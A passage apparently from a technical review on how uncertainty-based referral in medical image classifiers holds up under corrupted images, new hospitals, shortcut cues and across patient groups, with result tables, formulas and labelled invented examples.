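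Some of the difference on X-rays may come from the labels. Each collection has its own way of turning radiologists' reports into labels, and corrupting the images can't reproduce these differences in labelling.

A more basic problem is that researchers choose how severe the corruptions are. Adding a stronger level of noise worsens the average result on corrupted images but doesn't change the result at the new hospital. Researchers could choose levels that reproduce the drop at a particular hospital, but they would need labelled images from that hospital.

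Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, found an even larger mismatch for a network that outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs. The network was trained on one small dataset, DRIVE. Maganti tested it on two others, one with images of children, and separately on DRIVE images with added noise and blur. The error-detection AUC in the table is the same measure as in the lymph-node study, calculated over pixels instead of patches.

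| Test images | Dice | Error-detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE, first experiment | 0.791 | 0.850 |
| STARE | 0.727 | 0.846 |
| CHASE_DB1 (children) | 0.726 | 0.835 |
| DRIVE, second experiment | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| DRIVE, mild noise and blur | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| DRIVE, strong noise, blur and lower resolution | 0.186 | 0.655 |

The starting values differ between the two experiments, so only the changes are comparable. Mild corruption lowered Dice by about 25 points, nearly four times as much as either new collection did. It also made errors much harder to find, whereas the new collections barely affected how easily errors could be found. Referring the most uncertain pixels cut the error rate on the rest by 46% on clean images, 8% under mild corruption and 25% under strong corruption, so the benefit of referral did not decline steadily with severity.

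The study is small, with 20 images in the DRIVE test set, and the error-detection AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across five splits of the training images, so much of the drop under corruption could be due to chance. The AUC was slightly lower on both new collections, so Maganti goes too far in claiming that the uncertainty signal is most reliable on unfamiliar images. Still, a developer who had run only the corruption test would have expected the signal to do worse on those collections than it did.

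### The ranking of methods

A developer who only wants to choose a method needs tests that rank the methods correctly, even if the exact values are wrong. The ranking can be checked with the averages published by Bungert and colleagues. The table gives the rank correlation between the order of the nine scores in a developer's own tests and their order under each real shift. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

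| Real shift | Predicted from unshifted images | Predicted from corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new collection | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions, new clinic | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Lung nodules, unfamiliar types | −0.51 | 0.81 |
| Skin lesions, unfamiliar types | −0.28 | −0.56 |

These correlations are rough, because several of the scores are variants of each other and many differ by only a fraction of a point. Even so, results on corrupted images predicted the order under real shifts better than results on unshifted images did in four of the five cases, and much better in two. For example, the DeepGamblers network with softmax confidence had the best AURC on unshifted X-rays but came eighth out of nine on new collections. It also came eighth under corruptions, so testing on corrupted images would have given the developer a reason to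 avoid it.

The correlation was close to zero for cell images, and even methods that kept the same rank could differ from the others by very different amounts. ConfidNet had the worst AURC under both kinds of shift. It trailed dropout-averaged softmax confidence by about 7 points under corruptions (63.7% against 56.5%) but by 30 points on new batches (61.9% against 31.8%), so the corruption test far understated its disadvantage.

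The ranking of the scores partly reversed on skin lesions of unfamiliar types. The DeVries and Taylor score and the DeepGamblers score, which had the two worst AURCs under corruptions, had the best on these lesions. Their AURCs were still above 45%, so this result is no reason to use them.

Averages also hide how much a method's results can change within one kind of shift. DeVries and Taylor's method was the best of the nine when New York was the new clinic, but other methods did better when Barcelona was. On X-rays, dropout made every score worse at every level of darkening but improved results under brightening. Results at one outside clinic may therefore not predict results at another, so this weakness is not specific to artificial corruptions. For a hospital that knows its X-rays are darker than the training images, the result for darkening is more useful than the average over all corruptions.

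*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared many of the same scores on photographs and on Camelyon17 tissue patches from a new hospital. The table gives AURC for the paper's convolutional networks.

| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 9.3% | 28.9% | 14.3% |
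| Dropout-averaged softmax | 8.1% | 26.9% | 15.1% |
| DeepGamblers network, dropout-averaged softmax | 8.2% | 26.8% | 27.3% |
| ConfidNet | 8.9% | 29.0% | 13.2% |

Dropout improved results on corrupted photographs but slightly worsened them on tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17). Training with DeepGamblers appeared harmless on the photographs but nearly doubled AURC on the tissue. ConfidNet, which did badly on new batches of cell images, outperformed every other score on Camelyon17.

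Corruptions are harder to compare with a real shift here than in the biomedical study, because the images also change from photographs to tissue. On CIFAR-100, the scores ranked in almost the same order under corruptions as in a test on kinds of object missing from training. This suggests that the ranking may carry over better within one type of image than from photographs to tissue. Corrupted tissue patches would have given a fairer test of whether corruptions predict results on Camelyon17.

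Seligmann and colleagues found that much of the performance drop on Camelyon17 comes from batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal features using averages from the training data. They therefore consider the dataset less useful for comparing uncertainty methods fairly. A method's rank there may depend partly on which layers the network contains.

Even numerical precision can change the order. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of a vision transformer's highest probabilities to exactly 1, so different images get tied scores. Switching to 64 bits cut the AURC of softmax confidence on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 0.35% to 0.095%. Comparisons that ignore this can make softmax confidence look worse than it is.

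### The type of failure

Noise, blur and low contrast remove information from an image, and a model that can no longer detect a finding should become less certain. Images from a new hospital may instead contain something that the model misidentifies as a familiar object, and it can do this without becoming less certain.

In *Arctique*, Franzen, Winklmayr and colleagues (2024) produced both effects with computer-generated images of colon tissue. Their software builds the tissue in three dimensions, fills it with cells, cuts a virtual slice and stains it. Because the software places every cell, the labels are exact, and the researchers can change one feature of the tissue without altering the rest. They tested softmax confidence, test-time augmentation, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

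In one experiment, the stain was gradually removed from the cell nuclei. The networks became less accurate at finding nuclei and their uncertainty rose, as referral requires. In another, red blood cells and red stains were added. The networks had learned to recognize eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, by their reddish colour, so they labelled the red blood cells as eosinophils. Accuracy fell significantly while uncertainty stayed about the same, and the deep ensemble became slightly more certain. Uncertainty was particularly low in the areas with red blood cells, so referral would have missed the regions with the new errors.

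The two experiments used different tasks, finding nuclei and naming cell types, so the comparison is not exact. The images are also artificial, although networks trained only on them had some success on real tissue. An ordinary corruption test would probably have missed the problem with blood cells, because blurring or darkening the whole image does not add cells.

The skin results show a similar contrast on real images. AURC was below 1% under corruptions but about 49% on unfamiliar lesion types, where roughly half of the retained answers were wrong. Bungert and colleagues examined some of these errors and found benign lesions with rough skin and irregular shapes, much like the malignant lesions in the training data. Among the images from New York, they found malignant lesions that were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in training, so the model classified them as benign.

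Corruptions can sometimes cause this kind of error too. For example, brightening made the skin of a malignant lesion look smoother, and the model confidently classified it as benign. But an average over many corruptions gives little weight to such cases. Poor image quality also doesn't always lower a model's confidence in practice, since most RETINA models were more certain about the noisier Indian photographs.

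Corruption studies often report calibration error without its sign, which hides the direction of the mistake. A model with 80% accuracy has a calibration error of 0.1 whether its confidence is 90% or 70%. Seligmann and colleagues use a signed version:

signed calibration error = sum over confidence bins of (share of cases in the bin × (accuracy − confidence))

Accuracy minus mean confidence is −0.1 for the overconfident model and +0.1 for the underconfident one. With a fixed referral threshold, the overconfident model would refer too few cases and the underconfident one too many. If developers reported this difference for both corrupted images and images from a new site, readers could see whether the model's confidence is too high on both, too low on both, or wrong in different directions.

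### Corruption tests as a minimum check

Blurred and low-contrast images occur in every hospital, so a referral system that fails on them is faulty even without a new site. A corruption test can find such faults early and with little effort. *RetiDual-Select* (Han and De Wilde, 2026) tested a system that classifies optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The system combines two large pretrained encoders, RETFound for retinal images and MedSigLIP for medical images in general.

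The researchers used unaltered validation images to set a referral threshold that should keep the error rate among retained scans at or below 2%. They used the same threshold for 15 artificial conditions: blur, noise, lower contrast, lower brightness and image compression, each at three levels.

| Test collection | Retained error, unaltered scans | Share retained, unaltered scans | Conditions with at most 2% retained error |
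|---|---|---|---|
| Kermany-4 | 0.11% | 94.3% | 12 of 15 |
| OCT-C8 | 1.35% | 92.4% | 2 of 15 |

The results differ between the collections partly because retained error started much closer to the limit on OCT-C8. It only had to rise by about half to break the limit there, while on Kermany-4 it could rise 18-fold. In both collections, a threshold that worked on clean scans failed under at least some ordinary changes in image quality.

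The test also showed that RETFound was sensitive to low contrast. When contrast fell to 40% of its original value, RETFound lost about 40 percentage points of accuracy on one collection and 57 on the other, while MedSigLIP lost only two or three. Stretching the brightness range of the scans before classification almost restored the original accuracy. A developer could find and fix this problem without images from another hospital.

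Han and De Wilde state that their study does not test a change of scanner, site or patient population. It uses software to alter finished scans, whereas a different scanner would also record and process the signal differently. Its two datasets are not independent, because 885 of the 2,797 test images in OCT-C8 are exact copies of images in Kermany-4.

Jaeger and colleagues' results with a vision transformer show that a corruption test can reveal harm that a test on unaltered images misses, but can greatly underestimate its size on a real shift. Dropout slightly improved the AURC of softmax confidence on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, from 0.095% to 0.086%, but nearly doubled it under corruptions, from 0.98% to 1.82%. On Camelyon17 patches from a new hospital, dropout raised AURC from 6.3% to 30.4%.

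Passing a test on artificial corruptions is weaker evidence than failing one, because the test leaves out new types of disease, unfamiliar objects and different labels. Developers also need to report results for each condition separately. Han and De Wilde tried giving the two encoders a different weight for each scan, which raised average accuracy over the 15 conditions by 0.30 percentage points on Kermany-4 and 1.27 on OCT-C8. When the strongest reduction in contrast was excluded, average accuracy fell by 0.01 and 0.06 points.

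## Confident errors that referral does not catch

The retained error rate measures how often the model is wrong on the cases it does not refer, but it does not explain why the model was confident in those errors. Researchers have to examine individual images to find the reasons, and few have done so with images from a new hospital. The known cases have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

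### Disease that looks like healthy tissue

If a disease lacks the features that the model learned from its training patients, the model may confidently classify the tissue as healthy. Bungert and colleagues examined the clearest case, a group of skin cancers from New York that looked unlike the cancers in the training data. The lymph-node networks probably missed lobular tumours for the same reason. Severe disease does not necessarily make a model less certain either. RETINA's dropout network was usually more certain about severe retinopathy than about familiar grades.

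### Markers, devices and other hospital cues

A model can also learn to detect the hospital instead of the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

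Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network can easily learn this shortcut. One trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. One cue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Removing the markers would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital.

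Zech and colleagues then drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall share with pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same share, the model's AUC was 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the share was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut therefore made the model look better to its developers but perform worse elsewhere.

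DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same problem in COVID-19 models. They copied the design of several earlier studies, in which all the infected patients came from one source and all the others from another. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a different hospital system. They also swapped the left-right markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the infected patient and rose by 13.85 for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the log odds far less.

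A rise of 13.85 would turn a probability of 1% into 99.99%. Entropy would be close to zero before and after the swap, so referral would not catch the error. This is an inference, because neither team measured uncertainty.

Ghoshal and Tucker (2020), in *Estimating Uncertainty and Interpretability in Deep Learning for Coronavirus (COVID-19) Detection*, found that uncertainty was highly correlated with accuracy, according to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*. But DeGrave and colleagues list Ghoshal and Tucker's study among those that took images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another. If the test images came from the same sources, features that identify the hospital would have pointed to the right diagnosis in testing as well as in training, and the correlation would not show what happens when those features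 are misleading.

Cues can also come from the patients. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* notes that most published COVID-19 papers took their uninfected X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data by telling children from adults. Careful collection of images seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between images of infected and uninfected patients in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

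Some cues are present at every hospital, so testing at a new site does not reveal that a network relies on them. Zech and colleagues describe a possible case involving pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. Untreated patients in an emergency department most need a diagnosis, but they have no tube, so the network could miss their pneumothorax. Their images contain nothing unfamiliar that might raise the network's uncertainty.

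### Mistakes shared by a whole ensemble

An ensemble does not help when all its members make the same mistake, as they did on Zenk and colleagues' kidney scan. Chest X-rays provide further, indirect evidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on images without any medical devices, then tested them on images of patients with pacemakers. They measured how well each score separated these images from familiar ones, where chance would give 50%. A single network's softmax confidence scored 58.4% and an ensemble of three scored 59.7%.

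If the three networks had often disagreed about the pacemaker images, their averaged confidence would have dropped and the ensemble would have better distinguished those images from familiar ones. However, the test measured how well the ensemble recognized unfamiliar images, and the networks may have diagnosed many of the pacemaker patients correctly.

### Errors in the reference diagnosis

A confident prediction can count as an error because the label is wrong or because two hospitals define the diagnosis differently. At Mount Sinai, the software that read the radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. A model that learned the NIH definition could therefore be marked wrong for confidently predicting that a Mount Sinai patient had no pneumonia. Zech and colleagues did not measure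 how often this happened. They believe that Mount Sinai's sicker patients also contributed to its high share of pneumonia.

Experts also differ in how they outline lesions. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (González, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2022) examines a COVID-19 scan in which the network found every lesion but drew some of them too large. The experts who outlined the training scans had marked broad areas around each lesion, and the network had learned to do the same. In such cases, a higher referral rate would only send more correct answers to the expert.

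### Distance from the training data

González and colleagues looked for a score that does not depend on the network's probabilities. They trained a U-Net on CT scans of 160 COVID-19 patients from several countries, then measured how far the network's internal features for a new scan lay from those for the training scans. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes four steps:

1. Run the training scans through the finished network and record its features, the numbers that describe the patterns it detects. González and colleagues used features from the middle of the network, which worked better than those near the input or output.
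2. Calculate the mean of these features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together.
3. Extract the features z of the new scan and calculate its distance from the mean.
4. Refer the scan if the distance exceeds a threshold. In this study, 95% of the training scans were below it.

The formula is:

distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to combinations of features that were rare in training. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. One new scan has the values 2 and 2, and another has 2 and −2. Both are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the formula gives 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second, because the two features almost always rise together. A classifier usually needs a separate mean for each diagnosis, and the score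 is the distance to the nearest mean.

The outside scans came from two public collections totalling 70 patients and an in-house group of 100 patients, 50 with COVID-19 and 50 without. Most of those without COVID-19 had other lung diseases, such as bacterial pneumonia, tuberculosis or lung cancer. The table shows the share of outside scans that each score classified as familiar.

| Score | Two public collections | In-house, COVID-19 | In-house, other patients |
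|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84% | 42% | 62% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79% | 58% | 90% |
| Test-time augmentation | 77% | 32% | 28% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4% | 14% | 18% |

The network's outlines were much worse for the public collections than for home scans. Referral based on dropout would have let through about 55 of the 70 scans, and referral based on the distance score about three. In one of the 70 scans, the network marked several healthy regions as lesions, and only the distance score caught the error. González and colleagues note that even a trained radiologist might not spot it straight away.

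Dropout can miss poor outlines when a disease is absent from training. Among the in-house patients, the outlines were significantly worse for those without COVID-19, yet dropout treated 45 of their 50 scans as familiar, compared with 29 of the 50 COVID-19 scans. It was therefore less likely to refer the patients with the poorer outlines. The two groups also differed in scanner settings and dates, so disease may not be the only reason.

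### Where distance scores fall short

The distance score caught the bad outlines in the public collections largely by referring 67 of the 70 scans, and González and colleagues acknowledge that many of the referred scans had good outlines. Judging by the published figures, it also referred about 14% of the home test scans, compared with about 3% for dropout. Yet it missed home scans with poor outlines where the lesions were small or unusual. Consistent with this, Zenk and colleagues later found that the same method was no better than mean entropy at finding poor heart and prostate outlines.

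The score also changed more with the hospital than with the disease. Similar shares of the two in-house groups were classed as familiar, although the outlines were much worse in one of them. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports that Mahalanobis methods tend to detect a change in the type of image well but do poorly on diseases missing from training. One study in the survey found that performance was much lower on chest X-rays than on everyday photographs, and attributed this to the smaller differences between diagnoses on X-rays.

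Results also depend on which layer of the network supplies the features. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this with the pacemaker images and with X-rays of women given to networks trained only on men. The table gives the AUROC for recognizing the unfamiliar images.

| Score | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers except the last hidden one | 71.4% | 70.3% |
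| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Detecting unfamiliar images from the network's last hidden layer, the usual choice, worked less well than using plain softmax confidence. The best layer for detecting pacemakers was not the best for detecting images of women, and a hospital could only identify the best layer if it had examples of the change it wanted to detect. Anthony and Kamnitsas propose a separate detector for each depth of the network, but this requires several thresholds, and they chose theirs using the same kinds of unfamiliar images they tested the method on.

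Changing the network can also make the threshold unreliable. With HighResNet, the version of the distance score that González and colleagues preferred identified all the outside scans, but the published figures imply that it would also have referred about three quarters of the home test scans.

The ordinary uncertainty scores were no more consistent. On MRI scans of the hippocampus, softmax confidence flagged every outside scan as unfamiliar, while dropout with ten passes flagged none. On prostate scans, softmax confidence missed 82% of the outside scans and dropout missed only 2%. The distance score flagged all of them in both tests, so it may be useful as a warning that a hospital's scans differ from the training data, but it cannot replace a score that ranks scans by risk of error.

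Distance would not help with a cue such as the chest tube, even as a warning. An untreated patient's X-ray may lie close to the healthy training images because it also has no tube.

### Confident errors without a change of site

Some confident errors would occur even if a model were used only at the hospital where it was trained. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including retinal photographs, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. None consistently beat softmax confidence. Ensembles classified more images correctly, but were not consistently better at giving their remaining errors lower confidence than their correct classifications.

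Bernhardt and colleagues trained every network with dropout, even when they did not use it to estimate uncertainty, but the ordinary network in RETINA was trained without it. The results fit Jaskari and colleagues' suspicion that better training explains part of the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods.

One of the nine, TrustScore, is a distance score that divides the distance to the nearest training image from any other class by the distance to the nearest one from the predicted class. It did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax confidence on kidney cells and pneumonia X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features. This matches the survey's explanation for why Mahalanobis distance has trouble on X-rays.

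The researchers also set each score's threshold to refer 20% of the correct answers and measured the share of errors it missed. This share remained very high on most datasets, although the AUC for detecting errors was above 0.75 on all of them. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 means that this threshold would miss about 45% of the errors.

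Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that used chest X-rays and measurements from patient records to predict 25 conditions, such as kidney failure, in intensive care. The models' wrong predictions often had low uncertainty, particularly for rare conditions. For MedFuse, a network that combines both types of data, average calibration error was about 2% over all patients but 49% among patients who had the condition being predicted.

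If 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 7%, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its probability is 93 percentage points too low for the patients who are ill. A large error in this group therefore does not prove that the probabilities are wrong on average. Referral can still miss these patients when the condition is rare. A probability of 7% has an entropy of only 0.37 bits, so the model may clear them while the expert receives others with probabilities closer to 50%.

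Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised MedFuse's AUC on retained patients, averaged over referral rates, from 0.705 to 0.764, but overall calibration error rose from 2.1% to 4.9%. Lechuga López and colleagues found that the gains differed greatly between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

Neither study tests how referral changes at a new site. The intensive-care patients all come from one benchmark. Bernhardt and colleagues used one collection of tissue images whose training and test sets come from different clinical centres, but they did not compare the results with a test at the original centre. Both studies do show that a hospital cannot attribute every confident error to unfamiliar equipment or patients.

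### Missed patients in a screening programme

Missing disease is usually the most serious error in screening. A false alarm leads to further tests, which cause worry and expense but normally correct the mistake. Most people who attend screening have no symptoms, so a patient whom the model wrongly clears may not be examined again until the next round.

In an invented example, a model screens 10,000 people at a new site, of whom 100 have cancer. It misses 40 cancers and raises 500 false alarms. Ten of the missed cancers are on blurred images with high uncertainty. The model cannot distinguish the other 30 from healthy cases, and they are spread evenly over the 5,000 images with the lowest uncertainty. The expert reads every referred image correctly.

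| Invented example, images referred | Missed cancers found by the expert | Missed cancers left | False alarms left | Accuracy on retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 500 | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 250 | 96.9% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 30 | 120 | 98.1% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 99.2% |
| 7,500 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 99.4% |

When referrals rise from 1,000 to 5,000, the expert reads 4,000 more images but finds no additional cancers. Accuracy on the retained images still rises from 96.9% to 99.2%, because referral removes the false alarms. An expert who read a random half of the images would have found about 20 of the 40 missed cancers, twice as many as with referral by uncertainty. The expert would have to read about 6,700 images to find 20 using the uncertainty score.

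The hospital could instead lower the probability at which the model flags an image as suspicious. That would help catch cancers just below the old cut-off, but the model gave these 30 patients probabilities as low as those of thousands of healthy people. Any cut-off low enough to flag these patients would also flag many of the healthy people.

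## Unequal effects of referral across patient groups

If most of the patients whose images a model confidently misreads belong to one group, referral protects that group less than others, even when the same threshold applies to everyone. Groups can differ in their error rate on retained cases, in how often they are referred, and in how much referral lowers their error rate compared with no referral. Differences in referral rate matter because referred patients may wait longer for a result or need another visit.

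An invented example shows how an average can hide all three.

| Invented example | Patients | Errors before referral | Patients referred | Errors left | Accuracy before referral | Accuracy on retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 64 | 140 | 20 of 660 | 92.0% | 97.0% |
| Group B | 200 | 50 | 60 | 40 of 140 | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| Both | 1,000 | 114 | 200 | 60 of 800 | 88.6% | 92.5% |

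Overall accuracy rises by almost four points, but accuracy in group B falls by almost four. The model refers 30% of group B and 17.5% of group A, yet referral catches 20% of the errors in group B and 69% of those in group A. Sending 60 randomly chosen group B patients to the expert would have caught about 30% of that group's errors.

Referral still helps group B if the expert is right about the ten patients whom the model misread, because the share of the group that leaves with an undetected wrong answer falls from 25% to 20%. Lower accuracy on retained cases means that the model's remaining answers are less reliable and that the expert spent time on the wrong patients. A high referral rate isn't always a disadvantage, because referred patients get a specialist's opinion.

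### Misleading cues in five datasets

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a cue usually points to the correct answer but sometimes to a wrong one. They grouped examples by their combination of answer and cue, then tracked the group whose accuracy was lowest before referral.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as referral increases |
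|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or other hair in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water or land bird | Background | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs on X-rays | Support device | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless online comment | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

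Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, referring half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence, but it helped the worst group on the X-rays even less.

In the X-ray task, the model tends to do worst on patients who have fluid around the lungs but no support device. Like patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube, they may be untreated and most in need of a diagnosis. Patients with fluid but no device appear in 5,467 of the 112,100 training images. Jones and colleagues selected the images so that device and fluid were both present or both absent in 90% of them. This made the device a strong misleading cue, and the effect in an ordinary hospital could be smaller.

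Jones and colleagues tested whether referral favours some groups by comparing it with a reference that ignores group membership. The reference retains the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system, but picks them at random from all the right and all the wrong answers. In the invented example, it would give group B an accuracy of 82.6% on retained cases instead of 71.4%. The worst-performing groups in the five datasets also did substantially worse with real referral than with the reference.

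### Confidence margins and the direction of the effect

Jones and colleagues explain these curves through the margin, which combines the model's confidence with whether it is right. For a task with two classes, they compute confidence from p, the probability of the predicted class:

confidence = ½ × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A referral threshold τ sends every case with a margin between −τ and τ to the expert, so:

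retained accuracy = share of margins above τ ÷ (share above τ + share below −τ)

Their main theorem applies when the distribution of a group's margins is symmetric around its mean and left-log-concave. A distribution is left-log-concave if the logarithm of its cumulative distribution, the share of margins below a given value, is concave below the mean. Bell curves and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves meet both conditions. Under these conditions, raising the threshold steadily increases retained accuracy in a group whose accuracy before referral is at least 50%, and steadily decreases it in a group below 50%.

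The reason is easiest to see for a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. At confidence c, the ratio of right to wrong answers is exp(2mc ÷ s²). If m is positive, this ratio grows with confidence, so the most confident answers are the most reliable; if m is negative, it shrinks, so they are the least reliable. The table applies the theorem to three invented groups with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1, so every case with p below 88% is referred.

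| Mean margin | Accuracy before referral | Share retained | Accuracy on retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 52.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% |

The gap between the first two groups widens from 24 to 27 points although both improve.

A useful medical model can easily have an accuracy below 50% in a group that contains only patients with the disease. If it misses six in ten patients who have fluid but no device, its accuracy in that group is 40%, however well it does overall.

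The theorem does not cover every fall in accuracy. Group B in the first example starts at 75% and still loses accuracy, so its margins cannot meet both conditions. The worst group in the X-ray data also starts above 50%, but its margins are skewed towards confident errors. An extension of the theorem allows skew only towards right answers when accuracy rises with the threshold, or towards wrong answers when it falls. Jones and colleagues leave open what makes accuracy first rise and then fall.

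They also proved that the worst group can rarely keep up with the group-blind reference. If both the worst group and everyone else start above 50%, keeping up at every threshold requires that:

density of others' margins at 0 ÷ density of worst group's margins at 0 ≤ others' error rate ÷ worst group's error rate

In the first example, the right side is 8% ÷ 25%, or 0.32, so group A could have at most about a third as many borderline answers as group B, relative to its size. If the two distributions are log-concave, as bell curves are, and differ only by a shift, the worst group never does better than under the reference at any threshold, and usually does worse. The X-ray data roughly fit this case.

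These results suggest making the groups' accuracies more equal before using referral. Jones and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the network to reduce the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. The worst group's accuracy then improved with referral on all five datasets, at nearly the same rate as under the reference. Group DRO requires a group label for each training patient, but not for a new patient.

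### Skin lesions, brain tumours and Alzheimer's disease

In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) found that equal accuracy across patient groups did not reliably produce equally useful uncertainty estimates in three medical tasks. They compared ordinary training with group DRO and with balanced training, which uses the same number of images from each group. They estimated uncertainty using three networks, each run 20 times with dropout. They wanted the performance gap between groups to shrink as the uncertainty threshold became stricter, without a loss of overall performance.

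The skin lesion analysis compared patients aged 60 or over with younger ones. Each group had 1,985 test images with the same mix of eight diagnoses.

| Training method | Accuracy, 60 or over | Accuracy, under 60 | Melanomas recognized, 60 or over | Melanomas recognized, under 60 | Accuracy gap as referral increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.7% | 76.8% | 75.1% | 64.6% | Shrinks |
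| Balanced | 77.3% | 76.7% | 75.1% | 74.4% | Grows |
| Group DRO | 79.6% | 78.4% | 80.0% | 68.2% | Grows slightly |

Balanced training nearly closed the melanoma gap but discarded more than half the training images. For squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, only 104 of 522 training images remained. The model had recognized 83% of these cancers among older patients and 54% among younger ones, but after balanced training it recognized only 17% and 21%. The gap shrank from 29 points to 4 because the model became much worse for both groups. The test set had only 24 images of this cancer per group, but the decline is too large to dismiss.

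A model can also have the same overall accuracy in two groups but differ in how well it recognizes a particular disease. When Mehta and colleagues divided the patients by sex instead, the ordinary model was right on 83.02% of images in both groups, but it recognized 73.9% of melanomas in men and 65.3% in women.

The brain-tumour test compared 20 patients with large tumours and 20 with small ones. Ordinary training gave a Dice score of 0.82 for the enhancing part of large tumours and 0.56 for small ones. Part of this gap is expected because the same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for a small structure. Balanced training lowered both scores, to 0.74 and 0.49. For the whole tumour, it reduced the initial gap from 3.4 to 1.1 points, but the gap grew as the researchers removed uncertain voxels. They had first compared scans from two groups of imaging centres and found almost no difference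 in Dice, but both groups had also supplied training scans.

In the third task, networks estimated two clinical scores for Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. Errors on both scores were larger in patients under 70 than in older patients. The age gap grew with referral for both scores after balanced training, but shrank after group DRO.

Group DRO helped for Alzheimer's disease but not consistently for skin, whereas it had worked on all five of Jones and colleagues' datasets. This may be because the researchers defined the groups differently. Jones and colleagues combined the correct answer with the cue, so the training directly protected ill patients without a device. Mehta and colleagues grouped patients by age alone, so group DRO could improve average performance in each age group while the melanoma gap grew from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

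Mehta and colleagues show the effects of stricter thresholds mainly as curves and do not give numerical referral rates for each group. It is therefore hard to tell how much a smaller gap between groups depended on sending more patients from one group to an expert.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Few published audits seem to measure referral by patient group at a new hospital. Recent studies usually cover only part of the question.

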